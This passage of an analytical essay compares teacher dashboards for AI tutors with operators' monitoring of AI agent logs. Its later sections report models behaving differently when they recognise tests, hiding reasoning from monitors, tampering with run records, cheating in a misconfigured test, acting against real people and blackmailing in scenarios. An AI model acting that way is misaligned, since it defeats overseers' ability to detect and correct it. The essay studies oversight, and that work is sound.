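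Six instructors and eight students then tried the prototype in a three-hour workshop. The prototype contained 230 real sessions from 22 students, with the names replaced. After exploring it for about 30 minutes, the instructors rated it on a five-point scale, giving it an average of 4.67 for saving time, 4.50 for usefulness, 4.17 for privacy and 4.00 for trust. The students rated their comfort with what it shared at 4.25 on average.

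All six instructors chose "agree" for trust, but they had no chats to compare the summaries with, and because students' names had been replaced, they couldn't draw on what they knew of a student. The rating measures how believable the summaries seemed. Ma and colleagues did not test how accurate they were. The time saved is also the instructors' impression, since nobody used the dashboard to teach a course.

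Some instructors wanted more evidence. One asked for an option to inspect details for at-risk students, and another suggested letting students choose how much to share. The students were mostly happy to share a summary of their questions and the topics they found hard. One student did not want instructors to see "the specific conversation content or how many questions I asked". The prototype hides the conversation but shows the number of messages and the count of each type of prompt, so it meets only half of this request.

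Ma and colleagues' examples of risks are all things a student might do wrong. An instructor could use MRDash for a whole term without learning that the tutor had explained something badly.

### Teachers who could check the summaries

*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a spring 2025 pilot in Washington State that gave teachers both the summaries and the full chats. Over seven weeks, 21 teachers and more than 600 students used a platform called Colleague AI. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform. The teachers rated more than 140 summaries of single conversations.

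They judged half of the summaries faultless on all five criteria and about two thirds faultless on accuracy. They found 90% easy to understand, so at least a fifth of the summaries were easy to read but not fully accurate, and a hurried reader could miss the errors. Most of the faults were minor, and only four summaries had several problems on more than one criterion. Anthropic's staff rated 96% of their first-stage summaries accurate enough, but that figure includes summaries with minor deficiencies, so the two results may be closer than they look.

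Two kinds of mistake matter for oversight. Reports on individual students tended to describe students who tested the AI's limits out of curiosity as less engaged and in need of help. A teacher who knows the student can correct this. The conversation summaries also represented students' frustration with the AI poorly. This is a serious gap for anyone supervising the tutor, because that frustration may be the first sign that the tutor is doing something wrong.

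In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,479 conversations from the same pilot, in which 16 teachers had written the AI's instructions. Of these, 71% were fully on task and fewer than 1% were substantially off task, but 38% never reached the level of thinking the teacher had aimed for. For instance, a student might have recalled facts when the teacher wanted reasoning from evidence.

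The teacher's live display showed whether each student had started or finished, when they were last active and how many messages they had sent. A conversation could look fine on all three measures and still fall short of the teacher's target, much as the log of the deleted test looked like routine editing. The researchers found the shortfall by having a language model grade each conversation on a written scale and comparing the grades with the target. In a sample of 50 conversations, a human coder agreed with 87% of the model's most important labels.

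The teachers' instructions seem to have made some difference. When teachers told the AI not to give direct answers, it gave final answers 8.5 percentage points less often. But teachers chose their own wording, so other differences between their classes may explain part of the gap.

### ClassAid

Unusually, the ClassAid dashboard has alerts about the AI assistant as well as the students. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (*ClassAid*, 2026) tested it in one 75-minute class, in which 54 graduate students spent 50 minutes on two programming tasks. An instructor and two teaching assistants watched the dashboard.

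They could switch the assistant between four modes, for one student or for everyone. In heuristic mode it gives hints, in technical mode it gives code, in automatic mode it chooses between the two, and in silent mode it doesn't reply. The dashboard raised 15 alerts, and the staff dealt with 12 of them, including all seven in the first two rows below.

| Alert | What sets it off | Number |
|---|---|---|
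| Agent | In automatic mode, the assistant gives technical help three times in a row | 4 |
| Process | A student marks three of the assistant's messages as "disliked" in one task | 3 |
| Outcome | A student finishes a task in under three minutes | 8 |

The staff changed the mode for the whole class eight times. They began with hints, then switched to automatic mode after ten minutes because nobody had finished the first task. Once half the class had finished it, the staff gave the remaining students technical help, then returned to hints for the second task.

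They also read the logs of 46 students and changed the mode for 22 of them individually. One student who kept asking for answers got silent mode, asked why, and discussed independent thinking with the instructor. Five students got help in person.

This is very high uptake, and the 15 alerts can't account for all of it. The staff also opened logs because they saw repeated requests for answers, errors in code or low scores. But three people were watching one class for less than an hour, with a new tool that one of its developers had just demonstrated. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students learned more.

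The staff mostly used the controls to suit the students' needs, not to correct the assistant's mistakes. The clearest fault the dashboard exposed was that the instructor had left a concept out of her introduction, and many students were making errors as a result. She explained the concept to the class during the session, as the teacher in the Lynnette story did.

The alerts would have been poor at catching wrong answers from the assistant. The agent alert depends on the style of the assistant's help, not its correctness. The process alert depends on students' ratings, and they rated only 53 of 1,107 messages. Two instructors later checked the assistant's replies to 274 questions, and each judged fewer than 2% mostly incorrect. At that rate, about 18 of the messages in the class would have been wrong. An error would have led to an alert only if the student disliked that message and two others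 in the same task.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also interviewed eight programming teachers. One said that the dashboard could highlight students who often asked for direct answers, but that teachers still had to search for the actual questions by hand.

### Tutors who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in five UK secondary schools that gave people more direct control. The 17 human tutors checked every message the AI drafted before a student could see it, and sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of the 926 they edited or rewrote, 44.3% needed a change of pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after a student had lost patience, and 19.5% needed a change of tone.

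After the trial, the tutors reviewed the messages they had changed and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The LearnLM team present this as an error rate of 0.1% of all drafts. But the review would not have included any wrong message that a tutor had approved without noticing, so the figure is better read as a count of the errors that tutors caught.

Students who had worked with the supervised AI got 66.2% of first questions on the next topic right, compared with 60.7% for students of human tutors. The interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so it could be zero. No students used the AI without supervision, so the trial doesn't show how much the checking contributed. The tutors may have approved so many drafts because the drafts were good or because they had stopped reading closely. Planting a few errors in the drafts would have helped to show which.

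### Evidence or privacy

Teachers also asked for evidence in a project with no AI tutor. Davalos, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction*, used webcams to track where pupils looked while reading, and had a language model write a report on the class. Five teachers rated a sample report and generally liked it, though several found it too wordy. Two other teachers then tried a chat agent that answered questions about the data. Both found it helpful, but they worried about claims they couldn't compare with the raw data and asked for a way to check them.

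Two people are far too few to establish what teachers in general want, but their request is more credible because the teachers whom Aleven and colleagues consulted, those who tried Lumilo and some of the MRDash instructors all wanted something similar. People who want evidence may still not use it well. The new Magentic-UI display linked each requirement to the relevant steps, but participants caught no more wrong answers with it.

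*ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes another system, an AI tutor for a university quantum computing course with five students. It deliberately withholds the chats from the instructor, who instead questions a model about the logs. This is conversational analytics in the chat-window sense. The companion paper, *From Prototype to Classroom* (2026), explains that withholding the chats protects a space where students can ask things they might not raise in class.

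According to the model, several students stopped watching one lecture at about minute 42, and the exercises covered none of the material from minute 44 onward. The instructor could compare this with the course materials, and added exercises on the later part of the lecture. But nobody formally evaluated the model's accounts, and the instructor had also designed the system.

Students have less privacy than the companion paper suggests. It describes the findings as not traceable to any single student, but Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides acknowledge that the model reads each student's activity under a pseudonym and that an instructor could follow one pseudonym through a session. In a class of five, it might not be hard to guess which student that was.

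Students may ask fewer questions if their teacher can read everything. Linking every summary to its evidence is therefore harder to justify in a classroom than for agent logs. A safety team reading its own test runs doesn't have this concern, though a team reading customers' conversations does.

### Usage on a larger scale

A later report on Colleague AI, *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,891 teachers in 12 Washington districts who used it between September and December 2025, many more than the pilot covered. Lesson planning made up between 60% and 99% of use in each district. The rest was grading, making slides and images, and tools that students use directly, such as the AI tutor.

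The report covers how often teachers used the platform and how many messages they exchanged with its assistant, but not how often they opened their students' chats or the summaries. It therefore has no figure comparable to the 54% from ASSISTments.

### How close this comes to a test of transfer

These studies come closest to testing premise 1. Teachers in the Washington pilot judged one model's summaries of students' conversations with another model on open-ended tasks. They had the full text and some knowledge of the students, and they found the summaries useful but often slightly wrong. Their judgments are better evidence about log summaries than any evidence from Lynnette's mastery estimates, although the teachers mainly judged what the summaries said about students.

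For premise 2, the evidence on how instructors use such logs during a lesson comes mainly from the one ClassAid class. For premise 3, none of the studies measured whether a summary helped teachers catch more of the tutor's mistakes.

The comparison is also limited by the kind of fault involved. The AI tutors mostly asked too many questions, struck the wrong tone, gave too much away or left students thinking at too low a level, and such faults are common enough to find by reading a few chats. If 38% of conversations fall short, a teacher who opens five at random has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them, whereas an analyst who opens five logs has less than a 1% chance of finding a serious fault that occurs in one log in 600.

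The tutors also had little opportunity for serious misconduct. The LearnLM tutor, for example, could only draft messages for a person to approve, whereas a coding agent can delete a test or disguise a command. The absence of harmful messages is reassuring about that tutor, but it isn't evidence that its supervisors would have recognised an agent that was hiding something.

Researchers could run a stronger test fairly cheaply by planting faults in recorded tutoring sessions, such as a wrong explanation or an answer that the teacher had told the tutor not to give. Teachers would then look for the faults using summaries, raw chats or both. Varying the share of altered sessions from one in three to one in a hundred would show whether a display that helps teachers find faults when they are common still helps when they are rare.

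## How the teacher-student relation differs from the operator-model relation

Premise 4 is that no difference between the teacher's relation to a student and the operator's relation to a model undermines the first three premises. Five differences seem most likely to undermine them: the reader's purpose, the effect of being watched, the fact that a model's runs are all copies of one system, the remedies available, and what the reader knows besides the log. Following one alert through both settings makes these differences easier to judge.

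### One alert in two settings

Suppose the alert "stuck, repeating the same wrong step" appears in a classroom for a girl solving equations in a tutoring system. Given x + 3 = 10, she subtracts 3 from the left side only, and she has made this mistake in five equations in a row. Lumilo's symbol for unproductive struggle was a similar alert.

A company that runs an AI agent gets the same alert for 10,000 runs in one afternoon. In each run, a customer had asked the agent to convert a price list into another currency. The agent requested the exchange rate from an outside website, got an error, and has repeated the identical request every five seconds since.

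When a teacher or a safety team gets an alert, they have to work out what it means, who should act, how fast, and how they will know whether the action worked. The meaning is unclear in both cases. A student may misunderstand what an equation is, or she may be rushing. An agent may have a habit of ignoring error messages, but the website may have moved, or the operator's instructions may contain the wrong address.

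An agent can easily get stuck because the people who set the task made a mistake. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A pupil given an impossible exercise would probably ask for help or give up. An alert about a stuck agent may therefore need a quick response even if the cause is a harmless mistake in the set-up, because of what the agent may try next.

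### Whom the reader protects

The teacher responds to the alert for the girl's sake. If the teacher misses it, the girl loses part of a lesson and the rest of the class loses little. The operator has no comparable duty to the agent. It wants to protect the customers waiting for their price lists and the owner of the website. One run that sends a request every five seconds is a minor nuisance, but 10,000 runs at once send 2,000 requests a second, which could put a small website out of action. The website's owner has no contract with the operator and doesn't appear on the operator's display.

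Agents can harm outsiders. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the aftermath of a cybersecurity test in which agents went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker.

The difference in purpose affects how soon to intervene. A teacher may have good reason to wait, since nearly a quarter of the long struggles that Kai and colleagues studied ended with the pupil passing a later check. The agent gains nothing similar from struggling, because a run doesn't normally change the model, and whatever the agent works out is lost when the run ends. The safety team should therefore stop the requests first and then look for the cause.

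Stopping a run can take longer than noticing it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), an article for METR, links to OpenAI's account of an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The Luna study found that teachers also lose a lot between reading a display and acting on it, but a pupil who waits two hours for help doesn't harm outsiders, as an agent left running might.

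Purpose also affects who may read the log. The teacher reads the girl's working to help her, but an analyst who opens one of the stuck runs reads a customer's price list mostly for other people's benefit, so the customer has less reason than the girl to accept this. One answer is to restrict access to a few authorised staff, as Anthropic does with Clio. For the stuck runs, the display could also hide the prices and show only the repeated request and the error, which are all the analyst needs at first.

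The purposes of teachers and operators overlap. Teachers also protect third parties, for instance when they move a disruptive pupil so that others can work, and operators also want their agents to succeed. The first three premises, that a display informs its readers, that they use it and that using it helps, do not depend on whose interests the readers serve. Purpose does affect how serious a missed problem is compared with a false alarm. A teacher's visit to a pupil is short, so a needless one wastes little time, and a missed one seldom leads to much worse than some lost learning. An operator who misses an alert may let an agent harm somebody. Safety teams should therefore not copy the thresholds that suited teachers, but this is no reason to reject what the research found about how people read displays.

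### Being watched

Pupils worked harder and gamed the tutor less when their teacher wore the Lumilo glasses, even when the glasses showed no analytics. Some of the extra effort may have been for show, but the pupils learned more, which was the aim. An operator, by contrast, tests a model to find out how it will behave elsewhere, so good behaviour that stops when the test ends makes the result misleading.

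Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on some of the company's tests because it had recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed this recognition through steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model then misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8%. The same post treats this as a broken evaluation that interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, repaired.

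Evaluation awareness can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean set of logs. As a rough example, suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the runs it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of the tests, its chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving would be 0.92 to the power of 100, or about one in 4,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that it didn't have this fault. If it recognised 95% of the tests, it would misbehave in only 0.4% of them, and its chance of a clean record would be 67%. Analysts would then learn very little from a clean record, even if they read all 100 logs with perfect accuracy.

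In December 2026 AISI published a set of documents on monitoring AI systems. The *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. The technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

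One of these properties is how much of its working a model has to write down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The earlier models tested could only solve problems of about 6 minutes this way. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

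Models also react when they expect someone to read their logs. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. It may not have acted differently in those runs, so the figure doesn't show how many logs were misleading. But OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Pupils do more work when their teacher puts on the glasses, but an operator who announces a monitor may get a log with less reasoning in it.

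OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two rough indicators: how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. Companies do most of these things to make their models more capable, so they are unlikely to give them up for more readable logs.

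A pupil also cannot rewrite the tutoring system's records. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to tamper with their own run records and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. 凤凰网科技 adds that the agents' written reasoning was open about these attempts, and that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning. Rein concludes that operators should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input, and treat the systems that record and display them as part of their security. Research on teacher dashboards does not help with this problem, because the researchers could assume that pupils had not altered the logs.

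Rein writes, however, that current models seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The 10,000 stuck runs are easy to detect because a program can count identical requests without reading any reasoning, and the agent has no apparent reason to hide them.

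Evaluation awareness also matters less for logs of real use than for logs of tests. A model that is good at telling the two apart should behave as usual in real use, so those logs would show its usual behaviour. But they also contain customers' private material, which makes it awkward for an operator to rely on them more. A model that suspects a test even during real use might behave better there too, which would be welcome, but the operator wouldn't be able to tell why.

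### Thirty pupils and one model

The teacher can learn little about the other 29 pupils from the girl's mistake. A few may share it, and others will have different difficulties, so the teacher has to look at each pupil. The 10,000 runs, however, all come from one model. If a habit of that model caused the problem in one run, any other run that encounters the same kind of error may have the same problem.

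A model doesn't behave identically in every run, because each run has its own instructions and tools and an element of chance. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it misbehaved in 22% of runs. In a variant of the sabotage test, it misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. So a model's fault recurs at a certain rate, and apparently trivial details can change that rate.

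If a fault occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen logs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to four rates that Kutasov and colleagues measured before and after various kinds of training.

| Share of runs with the fault | Faulty runs in 10,000 | Logs to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2,200 | 13 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 19 |
| 3% | 300 | 99 |
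| 1% | 100 | 299 |

Even at a rate of 1%, one analyst could read enough logs in a few days. But these rates come from scenarios built to provoke the fault, and most faults are much rarer in ordinary use.

When a fault recurs across runs, an analyst only has to find it in one, and software can then search for it in all the others, as Anthropic did after the first break-ins. A single correction to the model or its instructions also applies to every later run, whereas a teacher who has helped one pupil still has to help every other pupil who made the same mistake. Catching a model's fault is therefore more valuable than catching a single pupil's error, which favours premise 3.

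Using a model to summarize the logs also creates a problem that schools don't have. The summarizer may be the same model as the agent, or a close relative, and may have the same blind spots. A teacher may have blind spots too, but they aren't copies of the student's. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of error message, a log summary by Claude may leave that message out.

A safety team's conclusions are also limited because observations from one group tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information about the wider population than the same number of unrelated observations would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than unrelated observations) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1 in both settings, a researcher learns as much about pupils in general from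 a class of 30 as from roughly 8 pupils at different schools, and as much about models in general from the 10,000 runs of one model as from 10 runs, each of a different model.

A trial with 10,000 runs can therefore look far larger than a classroom study without supporting a broader conclusion. It can establish a lot about one model, but operators replace their models often, and a display that helped analysts catch one model's faults might work less well with the next. Teachers also get a new class every year, but a class of 13-year-olds probably has more in common with last year's class than a new model has with the one it replaces.

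Pupils differ from one another less than this comparison suggests. Many of them may make the same error, as in the Lynnette story, and Luna had a section for such patterns. A good mathematics teacher expects some mistakes before the lesson starts. The difference between pupils and a model is large, but it is one of degree. It makes research on patterns across a whole class more likely to transfer. Findings about dividing a teacher's time between individuals, which is how Lumilo produced its gains, are less likely to transfer, because when 10,000 copies of a model share one fault, there may be no particular copy that needs attention.

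### Corrections and whether they carry over

The teacher can correct this by talking to the girl. Asking "What did you do to the other side?" might be enough, and the teacher will see from her next equation whether it was.

The operator has several remedies that don't require changing the model. It can stop the runs, block requests to the website, or add an instruction to give up and report after three identical errors. When customers are at fault, it can close their accounts, as Anthropic has done with Clio's help. After its agents acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened the controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By the start of October it could resume most of its testing.

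Such remedies are fast and easy to check, and they would probably be enough for the stuck runs. But they leave the model's habit unchanged. An instruction about repeated requests to a website may not help an agent that keeps entering the same wrong password. To remove the habit, the operator has to retrain the model or replace it. Even after retraining, the correction may not hold in situations that the training didn't cover.

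Kutasov and colleagues give the most detailed answer so far. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each took the tempting but wrong action in the three scenarios.

| What the extra training contained | Share of runs with misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
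| The same approach with nearly three times as much material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The advice set without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Thousands of examples of the right action made only a modest difference, but adding reasons to the examples worked much better. The advice set is the most interesting because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. It used about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of near-copies and did as well on the test.

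The choice of training set mattered more on a broader audit, which looked for misbehaviour in situations unlike the three scenarios. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. In the thought experiment, the operator's training would likewise have stopped the alert while leaving the habit in place.

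Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be an example. Anthropic trained it on artificial scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its 0% rate also rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Training on scenarios so close to the test may have taught it to recognise tests of that kind. This would explain both results, though neither piece of research establishes it.

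Other evidence on whether corrections carry over is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

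These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure well and searched until they found good methods, while Lindsey describes what tends to happen across a company's training. Together with *Teaching Claude Why*, these findings suggest that a correction can carry over, but that nobody should assume it has until a separate test shows it. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why their better methods work, and that those methods might become less effective as models grow more capable.

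This comparison could make the operator's position look worse than it is, since teaching often has the same weakness. A pupil who drills one type of question may do well on a test of that type and fail when the wording changes. The girl could learn to write "− 3" on both sides without understanding why, and then fail at 3x = 12. The teacher in the Lynnette story guarded against this by explaining why the procedure works. The finding that reasons worked better than examples of good behaviour may resemble this only superficially, because training adjusts a network's numerical settings and an explanation at a whiteboard does something quite different. In both settings, the practical rule is to judge a correction by how well it holds up on a new kind of problem.

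Checking that a correction lasts means giving the girl an equation of a different form some days later, without the tutor's help. For the model, it means presenting a failing tool it did not meet in training, in a scenario that the people who retrained it did not help write. If the safety team only checks that the alert has stopped, it can't tell whether the fault is fixed or the model has learned to avoid triggering the alert. This adds a condition to premise 3, because a safety team that catches a fault still has to show that the correction lasts, whereas a teacher who reaches a struggling pupil in time has often done most of what is needed.

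### What the reader knows besides the log

The teacher has known the girl for months and may remember that she was away when the class covered equations. The teacher can walk over, see the crossed-out work on her paper and ask her what she was thinking, and can find the cause and put it right in the same short visit. Holstein and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which pupils thought a teacher gave better one-to-one help than the tutoring software did. The study suggested that an important benefit of the software might be that it frees the teacher to give this help.

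An analyst relies mostly on the log. The analyst doesn't know the customer who asked for the price list, and the run has no history before its first instruction. The analyst can ask the model why it kept sending the request, but the model has no separate memory of the run, so its answer will be new text about the log.

Unlike a teacher, the analyst can use a tool such as Docent to rerun the agent. The safety team could take 100 of the stuck runs, restart them just before the first error and try three changes.

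| Change | Runs that are still stuck (invented figures) | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 of 100 | The loop is no accident |
| A clearer error message | 12 of 100 | The agent mostly fails because it misreads the message |
| An instruction to stop after three errors | 2 of 100 | A cheap remedy would work for now |

A pupil who is given the same equation again remembers the first attempt, so a researcher who wants to know what a clearer explanation would have done needs two groups of pupils and has to hope that they are alike. A safety team can repeat an agent's run without the agent remembering the first one, change one thing, and compare the results. This is better evidence about the cause of a fault than a teacher can usually get.

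Reruns have limits, though. The real website may have changed since the original run, so the team needs an imitation, which the model may detect. On a live system, nobody should repeat runs such as the one in which Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A rerun can test whether the error message matters, but somebody has to suspect the message first, and a teacher who knows the pupil may think of the right explanation sooner.

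Operators can also look inside the model. Lindsey writes that investigations of recent incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of its situation drove the decision. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards such investigations and towards monitoring the model's internal activity directly, partly out of concern that written reasoning will become less useful. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

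The teachers whom Holstein and colleagues consulted wanted to see their pupils' thinking. An agent's visible reasoning comes closer to this than anything a tutoring system records about a pupil, so the analyst has had a version of what the teachers wanted but may now lose part of it.

Some teachers, such as substitutes, have no more outside knowledge of a pupil than an analyst has of a customer. Analysts can also learn a model's habits by reading many of its runs. The difference therefore affects premise 2 more than premise 1. Teachers can doubt an alert because they know the pupil, while analysts need another reason, which they could get by rerunning the agent if that were easy.

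### The verdict on premise 4

The premise holds for faults like the 10,000 stuck runs, which the model has no reason to hide and which look the same whether or not anyone is watching. Because operators have a different purpose from teachers, they need to respond faster, tolerate fewer missed alerts and set tighter limits on who can read which logs. Having many copies of the model makes a fault easier to find again, and rerunning them makes its cause easier to establish. A safety team could still use methods from classroom research, but would have to adapt them.

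The argument fails for faults whose frequency depends on whether the model believes it is being tested. Evaluation awareness undermines premise 1 because the log no longer shows the behaviour the reader wants to know about, however accurate the summary. It also undermines premise 3, since a correction may lower the fault's test score without changing behaviour in real use. The closest classroom parallel is pupils who game a tutor or perform for a visitor, but a teacher can check what those pupils know with a written exam, where pretending doesn't help. There is no such exam for whether a model will behave well when nobody is testing it.

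The number of faults of this second kind is uncertain. The recent incidents left ample evidence, which suggests that most of the serious faults found so far are not of this kind. But investigators are more likely to find faults that leave evidence, so this is weaker reassurance than it seems. AISI also sees no sign that monitorability will stop declining by itself. Safety teams can use steering to check particular cases. If suppressing a model's awareness of tests makes a fault much more common, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team should not rely on classroom research to interpret a clean log.
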